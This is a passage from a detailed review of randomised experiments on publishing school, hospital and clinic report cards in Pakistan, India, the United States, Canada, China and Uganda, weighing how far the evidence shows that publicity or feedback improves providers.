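The researchers have given two different explanations for the gain. In 2017 Afridi and colleagues attributed it mainly to school choice. Private school pupils were 7 percentage points more likely to move to a higher-ranked school where both sides had the comparison, and the researchers found no general change in school buildings or teacher hiring. In 2018 Afridi credited the private schools' own effort and resources. An index of these, based partly on parents' views of the school's effort and its contact with them, rose by 0.26 to 0.43 standard deviations, but only where both sides had the comparison.

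The size of the average gain, 0.31 standard deviations, favours the later explanation. If it had come entirely from the extra 7% of pupils who moved to better schools, those pupils would have had to gain an average of about 4.4 standard deviations (0.31 ÷ 0.07), which is more than any change of school produces. In the villages where both sides had the comparison, pupils whose own parents received no card also gained. Parents may have shared the information with each other, but schools improving their teaching for everyone would also explain this.

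Afridi and colleagues also report that the gains came from more competitive markets, which would match the result from Pakistan. This finding is hard to interpret because they classed markets with a high Herfindahl index as competitive, and a high value normally means that a few schools have most of the pupils.

The results in the two countries differed most clearly for public schools, which improved a little in Pakistan but not in Rajasthan. Public school pupils in Rajasthan were, however, absent less often after their parents received report cards. One possible reason for the difference is that Pakistani parents heard the results together at a school meeting, which may have made it easier to put pressure on teachers. An earlier Indian experiment suggests that meetings alone are not enough to improve schools.

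### Village report cards that did not compare schools

Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues (2010) worked in 280 villages in Uttar Pradesh with Pratham, a large Indian education charity. A lottery assigned 65 villages to each of three programmes and left 85 as a control group. All three began with small discussions in each neighbourhood and ended with a village meeting, which the head teacher usually attended. The first programme explained the village education committee, a body of parents and local officials with formal powers to monitor teachers and request money. The second added report cards. Pratham trained village volunteers to give children a simple reading and arithmetic test, and the volunteers combined the results into one report card for the whole village. The third also added reading classes outside school, run by trained volunteers.

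The village report card showed how well local children could read, but it did not compare schools. A parent who learned from it that many children in the village couldn't read a simple story still didn't know whether the school was to blame or where else to send their child.

Neither the meetings alone nor the report cards improved learning, and the estimates were precise enough to exclude even small gains. Parents did not visit schools or volunteer more often, and teacher attendance did not rise. Children did not move to private schools, although almost every village had one and many poor families could afford it. Villages with report cards hired slightly more local assistant teachers, about 0.2 extra per village on a base of 1.2, which was the only sign of a response.

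The failure could have come from the lack of a comparison, as Andrabi and colleagues suggest, but much of the information seems never to have reached parents, which would have stopped the disclosure cycle before they could act. About 108 people attended the average village meeting, from about 360 households. Months later, only about 7% of parents knew that the education committee existed, compared with 4% in the control villages. Across the three programmes, parents' knowledge of how local children were doing improved by only 0.05 standard deviations.

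The reading classes show that the children could learn and that some villagers were willing to help when they could do so without having to persuade the school. Volunteers started classes in 55 of the 65 villages. Attending made children who had been unable to read anything 60 percentage points more likely to recognise letters. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that parents may have been too pessimistic about changing the public system, or unable to coordinate well enough to put pressure on it. However, a similar effort at clinics in Uganda had produced large gains.

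### Informing parents in Charlotte

In the experiments in Charlotte, North Carolina, by contrast, parents received information when they were choosing a school, and they used it. Every child in the school district had a guaranteed place at a neighbourhood school, and parents could apply for others. The district published a guide of about 100 pages in which each school described its own strengths. Parents who wanted test scores had to look up each school separately on a website.

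In *Information, School Choice, and Academic Achievement*, Hastings and Weinstein (2007) first studied the summer of 2004, when federal law required the district to send test results for every school to families at 16 schools that had missed their targets. The share of these families choosing a school other than the one their child was due to attend rose by 5 percentage points, from 11%. The letter also told parents that their school had failed and invited them to choose again, so the scores may not explain the whole increase.

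In 2006 the researchers therefore ran their own experiment, attaching a one-page list of schools, ranked by test score, to the choice forms of families at randomly selected schools. Among families at schools not under federal sanctions, the list raised the share choosing a non-guaranteed school by about 7 percentage points, from 31%. Parents responded most when a high-scoring school was nearby. At the sanctioned schools, where everyone already received the federal printout, the simpler page made no further difference.

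Choosing a better school helped only the children who got in. Popular schools filled their places by lottery, and 36% of the pupils who applied to another school won a place. Parents given the list chose schools whose average scores were 0.10 standard deviations higher, but their children attended schools whose scores were only 0.05 higher. Hastings and Weinstein estimated, with a wide margin of error, that attending a school one standard deviation better raised a child's score by about 0.4 standard deviations.

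Multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate of the gain through the selection route, about 0.02 standard deviations (0.05 × 0.4) averaged over the informed families. That is less than a fifth of the gain in Pakistan. The benefit for the district as a whole may have been even smaller, because a child who gets a place at a full school displaces another child.

The Charlotte experiment shows that comparative information can change users' choices. Hastings and Weinstein suggested that better-informed choices might press weak schools to improve, but they did not measure whether any school did. A fair comparison with the Pakistan experiment would need that measurement.

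### How far the village results extend

The strongest evidence that providers improved comes from Pakistani villages chosen because they had at least one private school. Parents there could choose among several schools close to home, and owners could change fees and timetables without approval. Results may differ in larger or more regulated markets, and non-randomised evidence from school ratings in Brazil and Chile is mixed.

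Test scores are also a narrow measure of a school. Andrabi and colleagues argue that basic skills were the obvious place to start, because fewer than a third of the children could write a correct sentence in Urdu at the end of third grade. They did not measure traits such as persistence. Schools may also have given up other things. Weak private schools shortened breaks, and good private schools, which had cut their fees, ended up with slightly fewer extras such as libraries, computers and fans.

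Some of the gain in Pakistan could reflect preparation for the test. Schools there knew that the researchers would return in a year, so they had good reason to practise the kind of question they expected. The schools in Rajasthan had no such warning, so teaching to the test is a less likely explanation for their gains.

Finally, the follow-up was short. After two years, scores were still 0.12 standard deviations higher in the Pakistani villages with cards. But the researchers did not hold a new lottery, so the same villages had received a second report card by then, and the lasting effect of a single publication is unknown. Two years is also too short to show longer-term changes in the market, such as whether better schools eventually replaced the ones that had closed. In the first year, 11 new schools opened, split almost evenly between villages with and without cards.

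## Controlled experiments with hospital report cards

Unlike the Rajasthan school experiment, a study of hospitals in Wisconsin could show how providers respond when only they see their scores, because one group of hospitals received its scores privately and another received nothing. Trials in Ontario, Quebec and the Chinese province of Hubei each compared two groups.

| Place | Providers | Report under test | Comparison group |
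|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 24 hospitals in the report, 98 others | Public, plus private detail for each hospital | Private report, or none |
| Ontario | 86 hospital corporations | Public | The same kind of report 20 months later |
| Quebec | 76 hospitals | Private | The same kind of report 14 months later |
| Hubei | 20 primary care institutions | Public, every month | No report |

The Ontario and Hubei trials tested publicity and feedback together, and the Quebec trial tested feedback alone. Only the Wisconsin study compared a public report with a private one.

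### The QualityCounts report in Wisconsin

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a cooperative of employers around Madison that buys health care for their staff, published a report called QualityCounts. It compared 24 hospitals in south central Wisconsin on deaths and complications in five areas, including maternity and cardiac care. After adjusting for risk, it rated each hospital as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected.

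The report listed the best hospitals first, highlighted with a band of colour, and the worst last, so readers could see the ranking at a glance. The Alliance put the report in the Madison newspaper, employers sent it to their employees' homes, and libraries gave out copies. Eight hospitals had poor scores in maternity care and three in cardiac care.

Hibbard and colleagues randomly assigned the state's other general hospitals to receive either a private report or no report. About nine months after publication, they asked chief executives, medical directors and quality directors in all three groups what their hospitals were doing to improve.

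| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maternity improvement activities, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Cardiac improvement activities, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low-scoring hospitals working to reduce haemorrhage after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |

The last row is the most striking because hospitals regarded haemorrhage as a major cause of low maternity scores. Hospitals that received a private report knew as much about their own maternity performance as those in the public report, but were far less likely to act on it.

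The 24 hospitals in the public report were chosen by location, not assigned at random, so they may already have been keener to improve than the others. Against this, hospitals in the three groups were similar in size and had similar ratings before the report. When the researchers asked where they had focused their improvement work over the past year, all three groups also gave much the same answers, led by pain control, the use of restraints and preventing falls. The public-report hospitals did more only in the areas that the report covered. However, the researchers did not survey the hospitals beforehand, for fear of prompting them to act, so some of the extra maternity work may have started before the report.

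Managers in the public-report hospitals rated the data's validity at 2.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.6 among managers who had received a private report. Managers at the lowest-scoring hospitals were the most dismissive. The public-report hospitals responded anyway, which is hard to explain if hospitals improve mainly because they learn from reports they believe.

The managers' answers about the consequences suggest that any effect of the public report came through reputation. Managers of hospitals that scored low in it expected it to harm their hospitals' public image, and managers of those that scored high expected it to help. Neither group expected it to affect market share.

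### Ratings, patients and reputations two years later

Hibbard and colleagues then calculated new ratings from the two years after the report. Only one of the eight public-report hospitals whose maternity care had been rated worse than expected still had that rating. About two-thirds of the 15 such hospitals with a private report still had it, as did almost as many of the 12 with no report. Better luck in the second period would have helped all three groups alike, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

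The improvement also seems connected to the work managers had described. At nine months, public-report hospitals whose maternity rating improved had reported an average of 5.7 of the seven activities, compared with 2.6 among those whose rating stayed the same.

Patients did not move towards the better hospitals, either overall or for maternity or cardiac care, but the test could have missed a modest shift. It used 2,234 hospital stays by Alliance members over two years, or fewer than 50 per hospital per year, and only some of those were for childbirth or heart disease.

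More than 85% of doctors in this part of Wisconsin belonged to groups tied to a single hospital, so patients who wanted to change hospitals usually had to change doctors too. This unusual arrangement may explain why managers weren't worried about market share. Where doctors are less closely tied to one hospital, the same report might also have worked by making hospitals fear losing patients.

The report affected hospitals' public image, as managers had expected, but much of the effect faded within two years. Before the report, 40% of people surveyed could name a low-rated hospital when asked which ones made more errors or had more preventable complications. Shortly afterwards, 63% of those who had seen or heard about the report could do so, but two years later the figure had fallen to 46%. About one in ten people exposed to the report said they had used it to choose or recommend a hospital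 during those two years, and almost half had talked about it with others.

### Did publicity add to private feedback?

The two-year result for low-scoring hospitals is the best-known evidence that publicity adds to the effect of private feedback, but it is based on very few hospitals. Only one of the eight public-report hospitals kept its bad rating. If a second had done so, the difference from the private-report group would no longer have been statistically significant.

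Hibbard and colleagues also compared all the hospitals, adjusting for their size and how variable their scores were. Hospitals with public reports and hospitals with private reports both improved more than those with none, with no detectable difference between public and private. This analysis doesn't support Bevan and Hamblin, who cited the Wisconsin study as evidence that public reports work better than private ones.

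The discrepancy came mostly from one large regional hospital in the public report, whose maternity rating fell from "as expected" to "worse than expected". When the researchers excluded that hospital, the average improvement was 0.69 on their scale with a public report, 0.37 with a private one and 0.10 with none. These differences put the effect of feedback at 0.27 and the additional effect of publicity at 0.32.

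Leaving the hospital out is defensible if the question is how providers react to a bad score, since its maternity score had not been bad. But the decision to exclude it came after the result was known. The hospital was also large, so its decline matters more to the average patient's care than the same decline at a small one would. The Wisconsin data support the claim that publicity affected hospitals with embarrassing scores, but they don't show that it improved the average patient's care more than a private report would have.

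Even the first claim needs some caution, because the public-report group differed from the others in more than publicity:

- The private reports contained less information about how other hospitals performed. Part of the apparent effect of publicity could therefore be an effect of comparison, which in Kolstad's model is what motivates surgeons.
- The Alliance had contracts with all the hospitals in its area and paid them for treating its members. A hospital might respond to a bad score from a paying customer even if the public never saw it. Hibbard and colleagues acknowledge that earlier dealings with the Alliance may have made these hospitals more responsive.
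- The ratings came from records that hospitals code themselves. When the researchers asked public-report hospitals how their scores would improve, 15% mentioned only changes in coding.

### Early and late report cards in Ontario

*Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care* (Tu, Donovan and colleagues, 2009) reported the EFFECT trial of 86 hospital corporations in Ontario, some of which ran several hospitals. The trial randomly assigned 44 corporations to early publication, in January 2004, and the other 42 to publication in September 2005.

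The report cards used 12 process measures for heart attacks and six for heart failure, such as whether a heart attack patient received aspirin within six hours. Research nurses collected the data from patients' charts, so hospitals had little chance to improve their scores by changing their reporting. The first release drew 28 television, 34 radio and 41 newspaper stories, with an estimated audience of more than 12 million Canadians.

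The main outcome was how often hospitals gave recommended care, as a share of their opportunities to give it. The researchers measured it again between April 2004 and March 2005, before the second group's results came out.

| | Early group | Delayed group | Adjusted difference (95% margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended heart attack care | 57.4% → 65.6% | 56.5% → 63.6% | +1.5 points (−2.2 to +5.1) |
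| Recommended heart failure care | 54.8% → 54.6% | 51.8% → 53.6% | +0.6 points (−4.5 to +5.7) |
| Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack | 11.7% → 9.8% | 12.2% → 12.2% | −2.5 points (−4.9 to −0.1) |

Neither measure of recommended care improved significantly more in the early group. Only two of the 18 individual measures did, and about one would be significant by chance. The margins of error rule out large gains but not gains of up to about 5 points.

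The fall in deaths is harder to interpret. Mortality was a secondary outcome, and the report cards did not include it. If the fall was real, early publication saved about one heart attack patient in 40, far more than we would expect from the tiny change in recommended care.

Tu and colleagues suggest that many different local changes may have added up. Ten early hospitals said they had started letting emergency doctors give clot-dissolving drugs without consulting a specialist, but the share of cases in which an emergency doctor made that decision rose no more in the early group than in the delayed group. All ten mortality comparisons in the paper favour the early hospitals, which is suggestive, but the comparisons overlap heavily because many use the same patients. The result is only just statistically significant, and without a clear change in care to explain it, chance remains a serious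 possibility.

About 73% of the early hospitals said they had started at least one project to improve heart attack care because of the report, and 61% said the same about heart failure. But they chose different things to work on, so few of them were trying to improve any one measure.

### Confidential feedback in Quebec

Beck, Richard and colleagues (2005, *Administrative Data Feedback for Effective Cardiac Treatment*) tested private reports in a Quebec trial called AFFECT. They sent 38 hospitals a confidential report on their heart attack care in May 2002 and sent another 38 theirs in July 2003. The report compared each hospital's figures with the averages for similar hospitals and for Quebec and, for drug treatment, with a target. On one sample page, 50% of a hospital's older patients had filled a prescription for beta-blockers, a heart drug, within 30 days of going home, compared with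 a Quebec average of 57% and a target of 85%.

To get the reports read, the researchers wrote to the chief executive, the head of the coronary care unit and the director of professional services at each hospital, and enclosed ten copies, a set of slides and a reply card. Hospitals returned 82% of the cards, so most of the packages arrived, but the prescribing doctors may not have seen them.

Between four and ten months after the first hospitals received their reports, 74% of their older patients filled a beta-blocker prescription, compared with 76% at the hospitals still waiting for reports. Death rates, readmissions and the use of other drugs were also similar. Beck and colleagues concluded that a single confidential report was not an effective way to improve care.

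That conclusion is a little stronger than the data support. Averaged by hospital, beta-blocker use rose by 9.6 points in the hospitals with early reports and 5.4 points in the others. The difference of about 4 points could easily be due to chance, but its margin of error runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 11.

Beck and colleagues suggest that the reports might have worked if they had been public, since Canadian hospitals receive fixed overall budgets and have little incentive to improve besides professional pride. Their trial can't test this because it had no public group. The Ontario trial allows a rough check, because it also measured beta-blocker prescriptions when heart attack patients went home. Publicity and feedback together produced a difference of only 0.6 points in that trial. The two trials took place in different provinces and counted prescriptions differently, but nothing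 in the comparison suggests that publishing the reports would have made them work.

### Ranking doctors' prescriptions in Hubei

The Hubei trial took place in Qianjiang, a city of about a million people, where doctors at primary care institutions prescribed antibiotics and injections far more often than the World Health Organization recommends. From October 2013, researchers ranked doctors and institutions every month by the share of their prescriptions that contained antibiotics, the share that contained injections, and the average cost. They displayed the rankings on posters in the entrance halls of ten institutions and sent them to the heads of those institutions and the local health authority. Ten similar institutions had no rankings.

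Yang, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Public reporting improves antibiotic prescribing for upper respiratory tract infections*, studied prescriptions for colds and similar infections, for which antibiotics usually do little good. Prescriptions for antibiotic pills fell by 9 percentage points relative to the comparison group. But the share of prescriptions containing any antibiotic fell by only 2 points, which could be due to chance, and was still about 88% in institutions with rankings.

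Yang and colleagues think money explains the difference. Under Chinese policy, the institutions made no profit on medicines but could charge for giving injections, so they would have lost income by giving fewer injections but not by prescribing fewer pills. Patients may also have resisted getting fewer injections, since many considered them better treatment.

Later papers on the same scheme reached different results depending on which prescriptions they included. In *Public reporting as a prescriptions quality improvement measure in primary care settings*, Tang, Liu and Zhang (2016) compared the year before the rankings began with the year after. For gastritis, antibiotic use fell by about 13 points and injections by about 11. Injections for bronchitis and antibiotic use among patients with high blood pressure rose slightly. In *Does public reporting influence antibiotic and injection prescribing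 to all patients?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) analysed all 748,632 prescriptions and found that antibiotics and injections became slightly more common relative to the comparison group, although fewer prescriptions combined several antibiotics.

The large number of prescriptions makes these results look more certain than they are. The researchers assigned only 20 institutions, not individual patients, so if one institution hires a doctor who often prescribes injections, thousands of prescriptions change together. Liu and colleagues treated each patient as a separate observation and describe no correction for grouping by institution, so their margins of error are probably much too narrow. Tang and colleagues allowed for similarities among prescriptions by the same doctor, but not among doctors at the same institution.

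The two groups also differed widely before the rankings. In the institutions that later had posters, 51% of prescriptions for colds and similar infections included antibiotic pills, compared with 25% in the others. This can happen by chance with ten institutions in each group, but it makes any comparison of later changes less reliable. There is also some doubt about whether the assignment was random. Tang and colleagues say they tossed a coin for each matched pair. But in *Effect of Publicly Reporting Performance Data of Medicine Use on Injection Use*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2014), from the same research group, describe their study of 20 institutions in the same city as quasi-experimental, a term for studies without random assignment.

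Patients' choices are unlikely to explain any effect the rankings had. Patients in Qianjiang were free to choose their doctor, but only 22% of the 302 surveyed ten months after the posters went up had noticed them (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Effects of public reporting of prescription indicators on patient choices*). Those who had noticed the posters understood the antibiotic and injection figures better than matched patients who had not, but were no more inclined to use them.

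The doctors generally didn't expect the rankings to drive patients away either, although they did expect them to improve prescribing, according to a survey of 154 of them in *General practitioners' perceptions of public reporting* (Du, Zhang and Tang, 2016). Managers in Wisconsin had likewise worried about their image and not their market share. In Hubei, however, the rankings also went to the doctors' superiors. Yang et al. suspect that pressure from managers and colleagues was a major driving force. If so, the rankings would have worked through both oversight and reputation.

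### Why the results differ

In the Wisconsin study, the effect was clearest among hospitals with bad scores, while the main results in Ontario and Quebec were averages over all hospitals. This difference alone could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose that publication leads the worst third of hospitals to improve by 6 points and does nothing for the rest. The average would then rise by 2 points. Both Canadian trials were designed to detect a difference of 5 points, so they would probably have missed it.

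Other evidence also suggests that low scorers improve most. Holmgren and Bates (2021), in *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*, followed 1,183 US hospitals and found that those with a negative public rating improved 8.4 percentage points more over the next year than those with a positive one. All of these ratings were public, so the study did not test private feedback. Low scorers also have more room to improve, and some had probably scored low because of an unlucky year.

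Having room to improve wasn't enough in Ontario, though, where hospitals were giving little more than half of the recommended care when the trial began. Their report cards covered 18 measures across two conditions, and each hospital chose its own priorities. The low-scoring maternity units in Wisconsin, by contrast, had one obvious problem to work on. A report card may change hospitals more when a bad score points to a specific fault that staff know how to fix.

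The Canadian data were also old. Quebec's hospitals received figures that were two to three years old, and Ontario's were roughly three to five years old when they appeared. Treatment had changed in the meantime. Between Ontario's two rounds of measurement, the share of heart attack patients who received beta-blockers within 12 hours rose from about 30% to more than 70% in both groups. A hospital that had already fixed a problem had nothing left to do when the report revealed it. But recent data don't guarantee a response, as the monthly rankings in Hubei showed.

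Lack of publicity can't explain the Ontario result, given how many people the news coverage reached. The share of the public who noticed a report doesn't seem to decide the outcome either. In a random sample of residents surveyed soon after the Wisconsin report, 24% had seen or heard about it, close to the 22% of Hubei patients who noticed the posters. Hibbard and colleagues stress that readers could immediately see which hospitals were best and worst, and that hospitals expected another public report within a couple of years, though the Alliance never published one. Both are plausible reasons for the strong response, but the study didn't vary either one.

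Publicity in Ontario created a different problem, because the delayed hospitals saw the news too. Of these hospitals, 47% said they had started projects on heart attack care in response to the early report, before they received their own results. In the early group, 73% started projects. If each hospital that started a project raised its score by 5 points, and none would have done so without the report, the average gain would be 3.65 points in the early group and 2.35 in the delayed group. The measured difference would be 1.3 points, close to the 1.5 the trial found for heart attack care, but the report would have raised scores in the early group by nearly three times as much.

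This is only an illustration, since starting a project doesn't guarantee a better score. But the problem affects any trial that compares providers in the same market or profession, because the rest can react to news about some of them. The Wisconsin study had a milder form of this problem. Hibbard and colleagues sent the public report to the other hospitals along with their survey at nine months, and maternity care providers later began a campaign against haemorrhage aimed at every maternity hospital in the state. Both would tend to shrink the differences at two years. The Quebec trial kept its reports confidential partly to avoid such spillovers.

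A better test would randomly assign hospitals to all three conditions and include enough of them to detect a gain of 2 or 3 points. *Basic Accountability to Stop Ill-Treatment (BASI)*, a 2018 protocol for a trial in rural Tanzania, randomly assigns health facilities to no feedback, private feedback or public feedback. The feedback is based on patients' reports of how staff treated them, and it deliberately avoids comparing providers because comparisons can discourage the weaker ones. The public group also receives social recognition as a reward. The trial can therefore test whether publicity combined with recognition adds to the effect of private feedback, but not whether publishing a ranking does.

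## Experiments that add community meetings to clinic report cards

People in rural Uganda who are unhappy with their public clinic often have nowhere better to go. Treatment there is supposed to be free, so the clinic loses no fees if they stay away, and the threat of losing patients should put little pressure on it to improve. Two experiments tested whether residents could instead improve clinics by discussing a report card with the staff. The experiments began about ten years apart and had very different results.

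### The first Ugandan trial

*Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) studied 50 public clinics, each with about 2,500 households within five kilometres. About half the staff were absent on a typical day, and patients waited more than two hours on average. A lottery assigned 25 clinics to the programme and the other 25 to a comparison group.

In early 2005, facilitators from local organisations spent five days with each chosen clinic and its community.

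1. Residents met over two afternoons, with more than 150 people attending each day. The facilitators presented the clinic's report card, which covered matters such as staff absence, how many people used the clinic and how staff dealt with patients. It compared the clinic with others and with the national standard, and posters explained it to people who couldn't read. Residents then listed the problems they most wanted solved.
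2. The staff saw the same information at a half-day meeting of their own and made their own list.
3. Representatives of the residents met the staff for another half-day. Together they agreed an action plan that set out what had to change, how, by when and who would do it.

After that, the residents themselves had to check whether the staff kept to the plan. The facilitators returned only for short review meetings, so the whole programme took ten days over four years.

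A year after the programme began, residents were monitoring the clinics more closely and fewer staff were absent, according to *Does bottom-up accountability work?*, a VoxDev article by the researchers who later repeated the experiment. *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, 2017) reports that clinics in the programme treated 20% more outpatients than the others, and that the death rate among children under five was 26% lower. It also reports that the gains largely lasted, with the death rate 23% lower over the next three and a half years. That last result is statistically significant in the paper's main analysis but just misses the 5% threshold in a simpler one.

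### The same meetings without a report card

Collecting the data for the report cards was expensive, so Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues also tested the meetings alone. In 2007 they randomly chose 13 of 25 other clinics in the same districts to hold the same series of meetings without performance data.

| | Report card and meetings, after four years | Meetings only, after two years |
|---|---|---|
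| Outpatient visits | +16% | −15% |
| Births at the clinic | +46% | −51%* |
| Death rate, children under five | −23%* | −13% |
| Death rate, first year of life | −28% | −2% |
| Deaths in the first month, per 1,000 births | −11.5* | −10.0 |
| Weight for age, infants (standard deviations) | +0.22* | +0.20 |

*Differences from each trial's own comparison group. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.*

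Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues conclude that the information was crucial. Their best evidence comes from the action plans. Meetings with and without report cards drew similar numbers of people and produced about as many proposals. Without a report card, residents and staff mostly asked for things that others would have to provide, such as more money from the government or charities. With a report card, they concentrated on staff absence, opening hours, waiting times and how staff treated patients. Residents who know how often staff are absent can tell whether a clinic's problem is lazy staff or too little money, and staff find it harder to blame everything on a lack of funds.

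The health results are weaker evidence. The researchers did not randomly assign clinics to one programme or the other, and the two programmes ran in different years. The second trial was too small to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in child deaths of less than 40%. When the researchers compared the two programmes directly, the difference in deaths under five could easily have been due to chance, although the difference in infant deaths was more convincing. Death rates in the first month and infants' weight improved by similar amounts in both programmes.

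The difference in clinic use is statistically clear, but part of it comes from the fall at clinics that held only meetings. A few days of discussion seems unlikely to have halved the number of women giving birth at a clinic, so chance may have exaggerated the difference.

As in the Pakistani schools, staff saw the report card too, so feedback may explain some of the gains.

### A larger trial with the parts separated

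Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, set out to confirm these results on a larger scale. They modelled their programme closely on the first one and tested it from 2014 in 376 clinics across 16 districts. They randomly assigned the clinics to four groups of 92 to 97. One group received the full programme, one received report cards and separate meetings for residents and staff, one received only the joint meeting, and one received nothing.

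The report cards showed each clinic's results beside the district average. About 100 people attended a typical residents' meeting, and about 50 residents and four staff attended a typical joint meeting. Facilitators returned every six months to check on progress.

| | Quality of care | Drugs in stock | Patient satisfaction | Use of the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme | +0.07* | +0.25* | +0.08* | +0.03 |
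| Report card and separate meetings | +0.01 | +0.31* | +0.07* | +0.01 |
| Joint meeting only | +0.02 | +0.34* | +0.06* | +0.05* |

*Differences from clinics with no programme after 20 months, in standard deviations. The quality index includes drugs in stock.*

The full programme improved care slightly. Patients were 1.5 percentage points more likely to have had privacy during their examination and 2.3 points more likely to have had their diagnosis clearly explained. Clinics were 5.9 points less likely to have run out of important drugs. Staff can largely control these outcomes. Even the drug supply depends partly on whether staff order on time and whether they steal stock to sell, a practice that 88% of households named as an important cause of poor service.

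The overall quality index rose only in clinics that had both the report card and the joint meeting. But drug supplies improved in all three groups, including the one without report cards, so clinics could improve them without a published comparison.

Raffler and colleagues found no sign that residents had caused the improvement. Residents did not monitor staff more, and staff did not feel more closely watched by them. If anything, staff in the full programme were less likely to think that residents would find out if a health worker failed to turn up. In Pakistan, by contrast, parents' contact with schools had increased. Raffler and colleagues conclude that the programme acted on staff directly, perhaps because they felt monitored or because they learned how their clinic compared with others. The trial can't separate these explanations, because staff and residents in the same place always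 received the report card together.

### Child deaths in the larger trial

Raffler and colleagues are also highly confident that the full programme had no meaningful effect on residents' monitoring, use of the clinics or child deaths. The evidence is precise enough to support this for monitoring and use, but not for deaths.

The programme prevented an estimated 10 deaths per 1,000 children, compared with a rate of 61 per 1,000 in areas without it. The margin of error runs from 26 fewer deaths to 6 more. The paper's appendix tables show that the lower limit, 0.026, is a death rate, although the paper gives it in standard deviations, which would make it tiny. A fall of a quarter in child deaths, as in the first trial, would mean about 15 fewer per 1,000, well within the margin.

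A separate analysis, which followed individual children, estimated a 6% higher risk of death under the full programme, but its margin of error is also wide enough to include a fall of a quarter. The larger trial therefore didn't reproduce the fall in child deaths, though one could still have occurred.

Deaths fell significantly only in the group that had report cards and separate meetings but no joint meeting. They were lower there by 20 per 1,000, or about a third. This is probably chance, since the analysis of individual children found almost no difference in that group overall, and there is no obvious reason why a joint meeting would cancel such a large gain.

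### Why the two trials disagree

Low statistical power could explain why the two trials found different effects on mortality. The first trial had 50 clinics, so only a large estimated effect could be statistically significant, and the trial may have overstated a real but smaller benefit. Low power is a poor explanation for the different results on monitoring and clinic use, which the second trial measured precisely.

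Follow-up time explains little of the difference between the two programmes' results. The first programme had produced its main effects within a year, and Raffler and colleagues found much the same pattern in theirs after 8 months and after 20.

Intensity is a more plausible explanation, because fewer than 20% of surveyed households near the clinics in the full programme had heard of the meetings. But the first programme also reached few people directly. Its meetings drew 150 people in an area with 2,500 households, or about 6% if each person came from a different household, and its facilitators came back less often in the early stages.

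Raffler and colleagues favour a different explanation, that baseline conditions had improved. Uganda's death rate for children under five fell from 117 per 1,000 births in 2004, when the first project began, to 59 in 2014. Programmes like this may help most where many sick children never reach a clinic and basic care is poor.

The researchers had planned in advance to analyze separately the areas where child mortality was close to the level in the first trial. Residents' monitoring rose by about 0.10 standard deviations in those areas, significantly more than elsewhere. Deaths fell by an estimated 20 per 1,000, although this narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. But the quality of care improved less there than in other areas, when it should have improved more.

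Other comparisons within the trial are no more decisive. On six of the seven measures of development, care improved more in the less developed areas, but only the difference between rural and urban areas was statistically significant. Clinics still had plenty of room to improve, since only 29% of staff were present when surveyors arrived unannounced at the start of the second trial. That seems no better than in the first trial, although the two studies may have counted staff differently.

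The first trial provides some evidence against the explanation. Mortality in its comparison areas fell from 34 deaths per 1,000 child-years in 2005 to 19 in the following years, yet the programme's proportional effect hardly shrank. Clinics that had already improved may have kept their advantage.

Trials in other countries fit this explanation better. In the six settings that Raffler and colleagues compare, use of clinics rose only in the three with the highest child mortality: the first Ugandan trial, Sierra Leone and the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. The Transparency for Development programme helped communities in Indonesia and Tanzania, where child mortality was 28 and 59 per 1,000 births respectively, draw up plans to improve care for mothers and newborns. It had no significant effect on pressure from residents, use of services or quality of care in either country. With only six settings,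 though, many other differences could produce the same pattern.

In Sierra Leone, more people used the clinics and fewer children died, but the quality of care didn't measurably improve. A programme can evidently save lives by getting more people to use clinics, even if the clinics themselves don't change much.

The **content of the report cards** may matter too. The first trial's cards included staff absence. The second trial's cards concentrated on residents' knowledge of their rights, use of the clinic and satisfaction with it. Raffler and colleagues acknowledge that residents can't learn from this information whether poor service is due to lazy staff or a shortage of supplies. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues think their own cards were useful because they helped residents make that distinction. Neither team varied the content, so this explanation is untested, but it would account for residents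 putting more pressure on staff in the first trial than in the second.

### What residents need besides information

Ugandan residents had little power over clinic staff, even when they knew what was wrong. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues describe a system in which a local committee was supposed to monitor each clinic but could not punish anyone. Health officials one level up could reprimand staff, and only the district authorities could suspend or dismiss them. Residents in the first trial had no more formal power than those in the second, so formal power can't explain why the first trial did better.

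In the second trial, the full programme improved care by 0.10 standard deviations where a local government official attended one of the meetings, and by 0.05 where none did. Officials chose whether to attend, and the difference could be due to chance. But residents' monitoring was no higher where officials came, which suggests that their attendance may have improved care through oversight. Innovations for Poverty Action (2018), the research organisation that helped run the trial, concluded that information combined with more oversight could change staff behaviour marginally.

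Patients' ability to go elsewhere seems to have mattered less. Care improved by 0.10 standard deviations where patients had few other places to go and by 0.04 where they had many. The difference could be due to chance, but if clinics had improved for fear of losing patients, we would expect larger gains where patients had more alternatives.

Residents who can't switch clinics probably have the best chance of using a report card to improve theirs when it identifies something the staff control, and when someone with authority will act if the staff ignore them. A school programme in Kenya gave some of that authority to the users. According to Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues, it trained parents on school committees to assess teachers hired on contract and gave them a say in whether to renew those contracts. Pupils learned significantly more, although the result doesn't show how much was due to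 the training and how much to the parents' power over teachers' jobs.

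## School league tables and grades: evidence from policy changes

Governments often introduce league tables with new tests and penalties for schools that do badly. If results then improve, the tests, the publicity or the penalties could be the cause. A policy that changes only one of these can help separate their effects. Wales stopped publishing its tables but kept the exams. Tanzania began ranking schools on an existing exam, with no financial penalty for a low rank.

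New York City and Florida gave every school a public grade. Researchers used regression discontinuity to compare schools just above and just below a grade cutoff, so they measured the effect of a worse grade, including any penalties attached to it, and not the effect of publishing grades.

### Wales stops publishing its tables

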